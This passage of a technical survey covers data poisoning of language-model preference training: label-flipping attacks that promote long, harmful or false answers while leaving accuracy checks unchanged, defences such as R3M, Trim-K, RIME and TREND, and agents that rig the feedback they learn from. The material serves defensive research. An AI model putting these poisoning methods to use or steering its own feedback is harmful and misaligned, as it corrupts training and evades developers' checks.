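The paper also gives conditions that rule out an attack altogether. Let B be the length of the largest shift any one flip can cause, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between the shifts of two different flips, so that μ = 0 means they are all perpendicular and μ = 1 means that at least two lie along the same line. No set of K flips can make the target policy exactly optimal if

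‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With B = 1 and 100 flips, the attack is impossible if ‖g‖ exceeds 10 when μ is 0, about 46 when μ is 0.2, and 100 when μ is 1. Chosen flips are therefore less effective on varied data, because the shifts they cause don't add up in one direction. If ‖g‖ doesn't exceed the threshold, an attack may or may not exist, and deciding which is computationally hard in general.

The experiments in that paper are small, and the targets were reachable by design. The attacker created a target policy by flipping seven labels among 50 pairs, and the algorithms then had to find flips that would produce it. They found the same seven. The resulting policy was 0.012 away from the target and 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean labels. This shows that good flips can be easy to find when they exist, but not how often flipping labels could produce a harmful target policy on a real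 dataset.

Published flip counts may also overstate what an attacker needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that takes a poisoned dataset and looks for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. A developer who sets a tolerance just below the smallest successful published attack would therefore have no safety margin.

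### Damage that accuracy does not reveal

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can miss poisoning. Wu and colleagues found that their attacks on the language model hardly changed this accuracy, and that small attacks on the other tasks changed it little. *RLHFPoison* shows that the policy can change a great deal even when the accuracy doesn't. Its attack rewards long answers, which cost more because providers commonly charge by length. The paper compares flipping the preference labels that most affect length with flipping labels at random among the pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

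| 5% of labels flipped | Average answer length (tokens) | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 63.1 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Random flips among candidates | 73.5 | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| Chosen flips | 85.6 | 69.0% | 9.9% |

The random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, while the reward model's accuracy on safety changed by at most a tenth of a point. The chosen flips advanced the attacker's goal further. They also damaged safety less, which makes them harder to notice. Another version of the attack mainly affected questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70% of those questions and on 54% of other prompts.

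Even a very large attack may lower accuracy only moderately. In Entezami and Naseh's dataset, a classifier found hate speech in a quarter of the pairs. The platform flipped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of these pairs, which is about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. Flipping all of them lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, by 6.7 points, and that of one based on GPT-2 by 3.3. The models trained on clean data were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a developer could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary disagreement among annotators.

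Entezami and Naseh then used the poisoned reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, and scored the models' answers with a clean reward model. The distribution of scores shifted even when only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs were flipped, but the shift followed no consistent pattern across models. The largest model had only 762 million parameters. The results show that the attack changes the policy, but they are weak evidence of how harmful a modern model would become. The study did not test a defence.

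### Votes from an ordinary user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, the model learned from votes through Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single responses marked good or bad instead of comparisons. In one test, the attacker tried to teach the model about a fictional animal, with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000. The 51% and 65% in the table come from two versions of this attack. When the attacker could also write the responses, the figure was 97%, so limiting the attacker to the model's own responses reduced the effect but did not prevent it. Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the change.

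Hilel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and honest feedback, using four false financial headlines and 240 training runs for each combination.

| Poisoned examples | Honest examples | Poisoned share | Prefers the false headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

Increasing the honest feedback fivefold cut the poisoned share by almost three-quarters, but the attack's success fell by only 12 points. The number of poisoned examples mattered more here than their share, probably because the honest feedback was about other subjects and never contradicted the false headlines. Adding honest feedback was the only countermeasure the 2025 study measured.

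Some targets took more effort. To make the model prefer code with a security flaw, Hilel and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, which raised the success rate from at most 3% to 53%. All the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model. A commercial service may collect far more than 10,000 votes and filter them before training. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persist under DPO, so they don't depend on KTO's loss function.

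Hilel and colleagues counted how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in a two-option question. A model can favour the false answer in that test and still rarely produce it on its own. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured both after DPO training on HH-RLHF with 10% poisoned pairs. The share of poisoned training pairs on which the model favoured the attacker's response rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. On new prompts, Pythia produced the response the attacker wanted only 30% of the time, and Qwen 7%. The paper suggests this may be because DPO trains the difference between two responses and does not directly make the preferred one likely.

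### What the tested defences achieved

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences against their own attacks. Two, spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift, find and remove unusual comparisons before training. The third trains a reward model, removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels, as in differential privacy, and then applies a Bayesian correction.

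On the language-model dataset, none of the three defences tested had a significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. Meta-Sift required too much computation to test at that scale. ALIBI helped considerably on two of the three robot tasks, and on Atari it was the most consistent defence, with removal by loss usually close behind. Spectral detection had little effect on the robot tasks or Atari. With 10% of the labels flipped, the attacks still often succeeded against every defence.

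Removing high-loss labels failed as a defence, which fits the ten-pair example, where the targeted flips left the average loss unchanged. Once enough flipped labels agree with each other, the honest labels on the same items have the high loss, and the defence may delete those instead.

Yang and colleagues, who ran the study of efficient flips, propose a method called Trim-K. It assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most, without trying to find out which labels were flipped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The team tested both versions on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting policy and one trained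 on clean labels, where 0 means that the two are identical.

| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips pairs that lead towards a chosen policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

All three figures in the second row include an extra penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Trimming removed most of the damage when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence deletes, but only 9% of it when the attacker had a specific target. A targeted attacker needs shifts in the right direction, which need not be the largest. Trimming also discards good data. At smaller attack budgets, this loss and the bias from the penalty can outweigh the benefit. The method's guarantee no longer holds if the true number of flips exceeds K.

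### When the learner influences its own feedback

In the PEBBLE loop, the agent's behaviour determines what the annotators compare, so the agent can affect what it learns even if every annotator labels honestly. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, and defines two properties that such a learning process should have.

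A process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. Writing R̂ for the reward function learned by the end, this means

E[R̂ | π] = E[R̂ | π′] for any two policies π and π′,

where the average runs over the environments the agent considers possible. The equality also has to hold from any later point in the agent's history. If it fails, the process is riggable, and the agent can steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

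A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's history h matters only for what it reveals about the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

P(R | μ) is fixed in advance, so the agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the correct reward function, but not which reward function is correct.

Suppose an agent can ask one of two annotators whether it should walk or stand still, and it adopts the answer as its goal. It knows that Ann prefers walking and Ben prefers standing. It can earn 2 points if walking is the goal and 10 if standing is, but it loses 1 point for asking Ben. It would score 2 after asking Ann and 9 after asking Ben, so it asks Ben and stands still. This process is riggable because the agent can influence which goal it learns. The choice is also wasteful under either goal. Asking Ann and then standing still would have earned 10 instead of 9 if standing is the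 goal, and 0 instead of −1 if walking is. Armstrong and colleagues show that learning a reward function online can lead to such choices, which are worse than an available alternative under every reward function the agent might adopt.

Suppose the agent knows only that the annotators disagree, and thinks either one is equally likely to prefer walking. Whichever annotator it asks, each goal then has a 50% chance of resulting, so the process is unriggable. The agent still influences the process, because its choice of annotator decides the outcome. If it got a hint about Ben's taste before asking, the process would be riggable again. The designers could make the process uninfluenceable by deciding in advance that only Ann's preference counts and treating Ben's answer only as evidence about hers. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments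 is rich enough.

PEBBLE's training does not directly reward the agent for rigging its feedback, because SAC maximises the current reward model's score and does not predict how the agent's behaviour will change later labels. Feedback can still go wrong in a similar way without any planning. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made a model unacceptably sycophantic. If users honestly upvote answers that flatter them, training produces more flattery, and filtering out dishonest votes does not prevent it.

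## Loss functions that limit the pull of a corrupted label

Under the cross-entropy loss, a flipped label produces the largest gradients on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. A developer can reduce these gradients by changing the loss, without first identifying the false labels.

### An outlier term for every label

Bukharin and colleagues take this approach in R3M, short for robust reward modeling for RLHF. They assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few, the outliers, do not. Every label gets its own outlier term δ, which R3M adds to the margin, so the predicted probability of the recorded preference becomes σ(m + δ). A large δ can account for an implausible label without any change to the reward model. But if outlier terms were free, they could account for every label, and the reward model would learn nothing. Each one therefore carries a penalty,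 and the loss for one label is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1.

The absolute value sets most outlier terms to exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty would give every label a small one.

For a fixed margin, the best δ has a simple formula. A negative δ would make the recorded label less probable and add a penalty as well, so it never helps. For a positive δ, the slope of the loss is σ(m + δ) − 1 + λ, which is zero when σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ. Solving for δ gives

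δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

The outlier term is thus positive only if the reward model gives the label a probability below 1 − λ, and it then raises that probability to 1 − λ. Putting this δ back into the loss leaves the cross-entropy unchanged for plausible labels and replaces it with a straight line of slope −λ for implausible ones. The pull of a label on its margin becomes

min(1 − σ(m), λ).

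Setting λ = 0.3 reduces the pull of a flipped label from 0.9 to 0.3 on a pair with a margin of 2.20. The pull of a correct label on the same pair stays at 0.1, so the flipped label's pull is three times as strong as the correct label's, down from nine times.

Training alternates between the outlier terms and the reward model:

1. Draw a pair and compute its margin with the current reward model.
2. Set δ with the formula above.
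3. Hold δ fixed and take one gradient step on the reward model.

Step 2 costs almost nothing. The same procedure works for DPO, with DPO's margin in place of the reward model's.

### How many outliers the theory allows

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. The proof covers a simplified setting with d possible combinations of prompt and response. With n labels and s outliers, the squared error is at most proportional to

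(4s + C·d) / n, where C is a constant.

If 10,000 labels contain 100 outliers and a million labels contain 1,000, the outlier share falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the error shrinks too. This can happen when a manipulator can flip only a limited number of labels. But a manipulator who controls 10% of the annotators produces s = 0.1n outliers, so the first part of the bound stays at 0.4 however many labels the developer collects.

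The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to the ordinary loss, so the case for the cap rests on the experiments. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for a single label. At λ = 1 every outlier term is zero, so the bound describes ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound's constant also grows very quickly with the size of the outliers. Reversing a label with 99% probability on a pair with a true margin of 2.20 requires an outlier term of size 6.8, which makes the constant exceed three million.

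### R3M on robots and language models

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using a training loop like that of Christiano and colleagues, with ten runs per setting. In the test closest to an attack, they reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in true reward in each batch of 64. The table gives the average return as a share of the return an agent reaches when trained on the true reward.

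| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah: cross-entropy / R3M | Ant: cross-entropy / R3M | Hopper: cross-entropy / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 64 (6%) | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 8 of 64 (12.5%) | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 16 of 64 (25%) | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but most gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods failed when 25% of labels were reversed. The gains were often larger when the scripted teacher made most of its mistakes on close pairs. At a medium level of this noise, Ant's return rose from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65.

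The comparison also favours R3M somewhat. The team chose both methods' settings by the resulting policy's performance, and R3M had an extra setting, λ, with nine values to try. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across tasks and noise types. A developer who suspects an attack can't choose settings this way, because they have no true reward with which to measure performance.

For language, the team trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on two public datasets without flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the responses to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation. With 800 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these gains are encouraging but not conclusive. Filtering out suspicious pairs and retraining required twice as much training, and did about as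 well on summarisation (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%). R3M also beat DPO when the team flipped labels at random, but none of the language tests used deliberately chosen flips.

### A correction for random flips

R3M makes no assumption about how the outliers arise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume instead that every label flips independently with the same known probability ε, below one half. Their loss subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

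[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

For a pair whose correct label has margin m, this expression is the loss with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε the label is flipped, which swaps m and −m in the expression. Averaging over the two cases cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves exactly ℓ(m), so the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones.

This does not weaken individual flips. The pull of a label becomes

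1 − σ(m) + ε / (1 − 2ε),

so at ε = 0.3 every label pulls harder by 0.75, including the flipped ones. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering flips everywhere in the data, which independent flipping ensures on average. The price is a larger dataset. To match the error bound for clean labels, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

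The correction can work very well in the setting it was built for. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. The average sentiment-classifier score was 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, the same as for DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, 0.1 worked best of the four values of ε they tried. The corrected loss then improved Llama-2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

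In the ten-pair example, the flips are not random. The table gives the fitted margin of one pair under each loss, with λ = 0.3 for R3M and ε = 8% for the correction.

| Labels for the better and the worse item | Cross-entropy | R3M | Random-flip correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (no flips) | 2.20 | 3.37 | 3.71 |
| 8.36 and 1.64 (random flips, expected) | 1.63 | 2.77 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 9 (eight chosen flips) | −2.20 | −3.37 | −3.71 |

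When the flips are random, the correction recovers the clean margin of 2.20 exactly. When a manipulator puts all eight flips on one pair, both losses make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. R3M caps the pull of the pair's one remaining honest label, and the correction treats that label as a random flip. Both losses strengthen whichever side has more labels, which helps if the flips are a minority among comparable pairs. Even without an attack, both losses exaggerate the margin, because they treat ordinary disagreement between annotators as corruption.

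### A pull that fades to zero

Under R3M's cap, a flipped label still has a pull of λ, however implausible the label is. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flipped label also levels off above zero under the random-flip correction, at a higher level than under plain DPO. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's influence by σ(m)^γ, where σ(m) is the probability the model gives the label and γ is a positive number that they usually set to 2. With γ = 2, a label with a probability of 10% keeps 1% of its ordinary influence, and the influence approaches zero as the probability does.

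They compared the methods on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Random-flip correction | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The correction did no better than plain DPO here, even though the label flips were random, so its near-perfect result on film reviews does not carry over to every task.

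Hölder-DPO's theory assumes that a model fitted to clean data would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fails when the flips are on close pairs, or when there are enough of them to shape the model. In the example's attacked pair, the one honest label would lose its influence. A manipulator who controlled the first sessions in a loop like PEBBLE's might exploit this. Once the reward model had confidently fitted the early flips, it would give later honest labels a low probability, and they would lose influence. The experiments did not include such an attack.

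### The fixed gradient shift

All of these losses limit a label's pull according to how well it fits the current model, which the attacker may already have influenced. Yang and colleagues instead use how far flipping a label shifts a pair's gradient. In log-linear DPO, this shift is the constant vector βv, where v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The gradient is −β(1 − σ(m))v for the correct label and βσ(m)v for the flipped one, where m is the margin, so the two differ by βv whatever the margin is. The length of this shift, s = β‖v‖, is the pair's impact score. Swapping the two responses changes v to −v but not its length, so the defender can compute every score correctly even from an attacked dataset.

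Trim-K deletes the K highest-scoring of the N pairs, whether or not their labels look false. With text embeddings as features, these are the pairs whose two responses differ most. Soft-Trim-K instead gives the pair at rank r, for r up to K, the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ).

In the main experiment, with K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top-ranked pair kept 9% of its weight, the pair at rank 24,000 kept 30%, and pairs near the cutoff kept almost all of it. The method approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and plain DPO as τ grows.

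### Trimming bias and surviving attack

Trim-K moves the gradient away from that of DPO on the full clean dataset for two reasons. Deleting pairs changes the average even if every label is honest, and some flipped pairs may survive the deletion. With the scores in descending order, s₁ to s_N, the total error is at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K·s_{K+1}) / N + K·s_{K+1} / (N − K).

The first fraction bounds the bias from trimming, and the second bounds the effect of flipped labels that remain after trimming. Only the second depends on the flips, and it contains the largest score left after trimming instead of the largest in the dataset.

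Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and the manipulator can flip 100 labels. Against plain DPO, the attack can shift the gradient by up to 100 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.2. Trim-K lowers this limit to 100 × 0.5 / 900, or about 0.06, but adds a trimming bias of up to 0.25. The total limit, 0.31, is higher than with no defence. This is always the case, because the formula's first fraction already contains the whole worst-case shift for plain DPO. The actual trimming bias can be much smaller than its limit if the deleted pairs push training in roughly the same direction as the rest. The formula therefore guarantees a maximum error but cannot show that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues also state that their bounds do not rank the methods.

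The proof also requires the loss to be curved enough to turn a gradient error into a limit on how far the policy moves. A quadratic penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting point adds curvature but also increases bias.

### Results by attack

Yang and colleagues also tried random flips in their 30% stress test on Stanford Human Preferences. They ran plain DPO and both trimming methods with and without the penalty. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean policy, so lower is better.

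| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest impact | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Random-flip correction, ε = 30% | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

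The correction was by far the best method against random flips. But under the targeted attack, it left the policy almost four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO did, even though it was given the exact flip rate. A developer who mistakes a targeted attack for random flips can therefore do more harm by applying the correction than by using plain DPO.

Trimming without the penalty also made the targeted attack worse. Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores, so Trim-K deleted about 20,000 flipped pairs and 28,000 clean ones. This lowered the flipped share of the remaining data only from 30% to 25%. Most of the protection against this attack came from the penalty, which alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. However, the penalty produces a divergence of 0.069 even on clean data. Two methods that train against a worst-case shift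 in the data reached divergences of 0.103 and 0.107, better than any version of trimming.

### Results by dataset and budget

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each. They measured divergence over two responses per prompt instead of 100, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
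|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty did not beat plain DPO on any dataset at any of the four budgets (5%, 10%, 20% and 30%). With the penalty, its divergence was at least roughly double that of plain DPO at 5%, but clearly lower at 20% and 30%. At 10%, the penalised version was marginally better than plain DPO on Stanford Human Preferences and worse on the other two datasets. Trimming added little to the effect of the penalty, even at 30%.

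These budgets are far larger than the 0.3% of labels that Wu and colleagues corrupted to promote a chosen response. At 5%, plain DPO was already closer to the clean policy than the penalised defences were, and a smaller attack would do even less average damage for those defences to remove. An average over many prompts can also miss an attack on a single topic.

### What a wrong K costs

Trim-K loses its guarantee if K is too small, but setting K too high also does harm. On clean labels from Stanford Human Preferences, where no trimming was needed, a K of 48,000 produced a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. Trim-K had the same divergence against the largest-impact flips, because it deletes the same pairs in both cases.

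Yang and colleagues also fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied the assumed K from 0 to 32% of the data. On HH-RLHF, the divergence of Trim-K rose from 0.082 to 0.110 as K increased without the penalty, but stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 with it. They then chose the best K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender does not have. For the two methods without the penalty, not trimming at all (K = 0) was best in 16 of 18 runs, despite the false labels.

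The log-linear experiments trained only 384 parameters on top of fixed text embeddings. With 30% targeted flips and a neural network of eight hidden units, the divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. The gradient shift in such a network changes during training, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. The guarantees do not extend to such networks, and the study did not train a full language model or measure the quality of its answers.

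## Filtering and correcting suspicious labels during training

Unlike capping a label's influence or trimming high-impact pairs, filtering involves deciding which labels are false. A filter compares each label with the reward model's prediction and drops, or sometimes reverses, those that fit badly. RIME (Cheng et al.) adds such a filter to PEBBLE's training loop, and later studies use RIME as their main baseline.

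### How RIME sorts labels

RIME measures how badly a label fits by its KL divergence from the reward model's prediction. For a label that marks one option as preferred, this equals the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice.

The threshold for keeping a label starts from an assumption about the correct ones. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the model gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). That leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite choice, so a flipped label must have a divergence of at least

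−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

In the PEBBLE loop, the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and the model may predict even correct labels badly on segments unlike any it has seen. Cheng and colleagues therefore add some tolerance:

τ_lower = −ln ρ + αρ + βs.

Here ρ is the highest divergence among the labels used in the previous update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training. In each feedback session, RIME takes these steps:

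1. Add the new labels to the stored ones and compute all the divergences.
2. Keep every label with a divergence below τ_lower.
3. Reverse every label with a divergence above τ_upper = 3 ln 10, or 6.91. The model gives such a label a probability below 0.1%.
4. Ignore the remaining labels for now. They stay in the dataset, and a later session may use them.
5. Train the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, relabel the replay buffer, and update ρ.

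For example, if ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the threshold is 2.14 with β = 3 and 1.34 with β = 1.

| Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Divergence | Early in training (β = 3) | Later (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | Keep | Keep |
| 20% | 1.61 | Keep | Ignore |
| 5% | 3.00 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | Reverse | Reverse |

In the experiments, the threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. So late in training on Button Press, the reward model was learning almost entirely from labels it would have predicted anyway. The initial tolerance matters a great deal. With 30% of labels flipped, the changing threshold gave a return of 741 on Walker and a success rate of 80% on Button Press, compared with 468 and 65% for the best of five fixed thresholds.

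### The warm start

At the first session, the reward model has not yet learned from any labels, so its predictions are a poor basis for a filter. RIME therefore trains it during exploration to predict PEBBLE's artificial exploration reward, which is normalized by subtracting the mean and dividing by three standard deviations, then clipped to between −1 and 1. RIME also keeps the Q-function that PEBBLE would reset.

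Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME to measure what each contributes. The table gives average returns on Walker and success rates on Button Press over five runs.

| Parts in use | Walker, 10% flipped | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
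| Warm start and reversal | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and lower threshold | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| All | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker, where labels were scarce, the two thresholds achieved little or nothing without the warm start. With it, they raised the return from 483 to 741 when 30% of labels were flipped. On Button Press, where the reward model had up to 20,000 labels, the thresholds helped a lot even without the warm start.

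### Results by task and error rate

The next table compares RIME with PEBBLE under random flips, with RIME's result first. In the last column, both methods get twice as many labels, or four times as many on the Hammer task, where a robot arm drives in a nail.

| Task and number of labels | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 30%, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 | 741 / 431 |
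| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 | 301 / 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 100% / 93% | 92% / 22% | 39% / 18% | 80% / 22% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 47% / 37% | 41% / 20% | 2% / 16% | 59% / 9% |

RIME's advantage over PEBBLE was largest on Button Press at a 20% error rate. At a 30% error rate with the smaller label budgets, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer, perhaps because a filter that discards labels needs many to start with. PEBBLE's success rate on Hammer fell from 16% to 9% when it had four times as many labels, which shows how much these averages vary between runs. On Cheetah, RIME did not improve on PEBBLE, with an average return over five error rates of 602 compared with PEBBLE's 605.

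Adding labels helps little as the error rate approaches one half. On Walker with 1,000 labels, RIME's return was 498 when 40% of the labels were wrong and 164 when 45% were wrong. With 10,000 labels, the return at 45% rose only to 313.

A much simpler filter, adaptive denoising training, provided part of the benefit. It drops a growing share of the highest-loss labels, up to 30%. With 30% of labels flipped, it reached 74% on Button Press, close to RIME's 80%, but only 572 on Walker and 38% on Hammer.

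Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with real annotators. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### Reward models that choose labels for one another

RIME's reward model helps select its own training data. If the model has learned something false, it tends to keep the labels that fit the error, and training on those labels reinforces the error. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) calls this confirmation bias.

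*TREND* (Huang, Levy et al., 2025) uses three reward models to try to break the cycle. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. In each batch, each model selects the 60% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest. The first model's selection trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of the task. The policy starts by imitating them instead of exploring. Demonstrations then make up half of the data for each policy update, and this share falls to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. Because the demonstrations involve no preference labels, they give the policy some correct guidance even when the reward model is wrong.

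With 40% of labels flipped on Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely. TREND's three models reached about 40% success without demonstrations and about 90% with one, so much of TREND's strength comes from demonstrations, which label flips don't affect. Demonstrations alone were not enough, since PEBBLE and RIME did much worse than TREND when Huang and colleagues gave them the same ones.

On Hammer with 40% flips, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct. Out of every 100 labels, it thus removed about 28 of the 40 false ones and about 12 of the 60 correct ones. A version in which each model selected its own labels did worse than TREND, whose models exchange selected labels, but better than PEBBLE.

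Huang and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can compare images. Gemini got 36.4% of the labels wrong on a drawer-opening task. The success rate was about 20% with no defence, 40% with one demonstration and 90% with TREND. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar exchange between two language-model reward models, but sort the pairs from large to small margins so that both models learn the easy cases first and stay at a similar level. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. With 40% of labels flipped at random, accuracy was 64.4% for ordinary training, 67.6% for one model filtering its own data and 74.4% for the exchange. With no added flips, the exchange produced a larger gain over ordinary training, from 66.5% to 77.6%.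 Some of that gain may come from dropping pairs that are hard to judge, as well as pairs whose labels were already wrong.

### Scoring behaviour by its similarity to preferred examples

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, do without judging labels one at a time. Their method, SARA, learns what most of the preferred segments have in common:

1. Break up the pairs, putting all the preferred segments in one set and all the others in a second set.
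2. Divide each set at random into two halves. One neural network turns each segment into a vector, and another combines the vectors of each half into a single vector.
3. Train the networks so that the two halves of the same set get similar vectors and the two sets get different ones. Draw new halves in every pass through the data.
4. Combine the whole preferred set into one vector, z*. The reward at step t is cos(z_t, z*), where z_t represents the agent's behaviour up to that step.

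The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A flipped label puts a bad segment in the preferred set, but training does not force the model to score that segment above the one it was compared with. If the segment has little in common with the rest of the set, it has little influence on z*.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on fixed recordings with 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task and compared it with the Preference Transformer, which uses a Bradley–Terry reward model. The table gives normalised scores on recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot.

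| Labels flipped at random | Preference Transformer | SARA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.5 | 84.7 |
| 10% | 86.3 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 49.8 | 82.9 |
| 40% | 58.7 | 65.8 |

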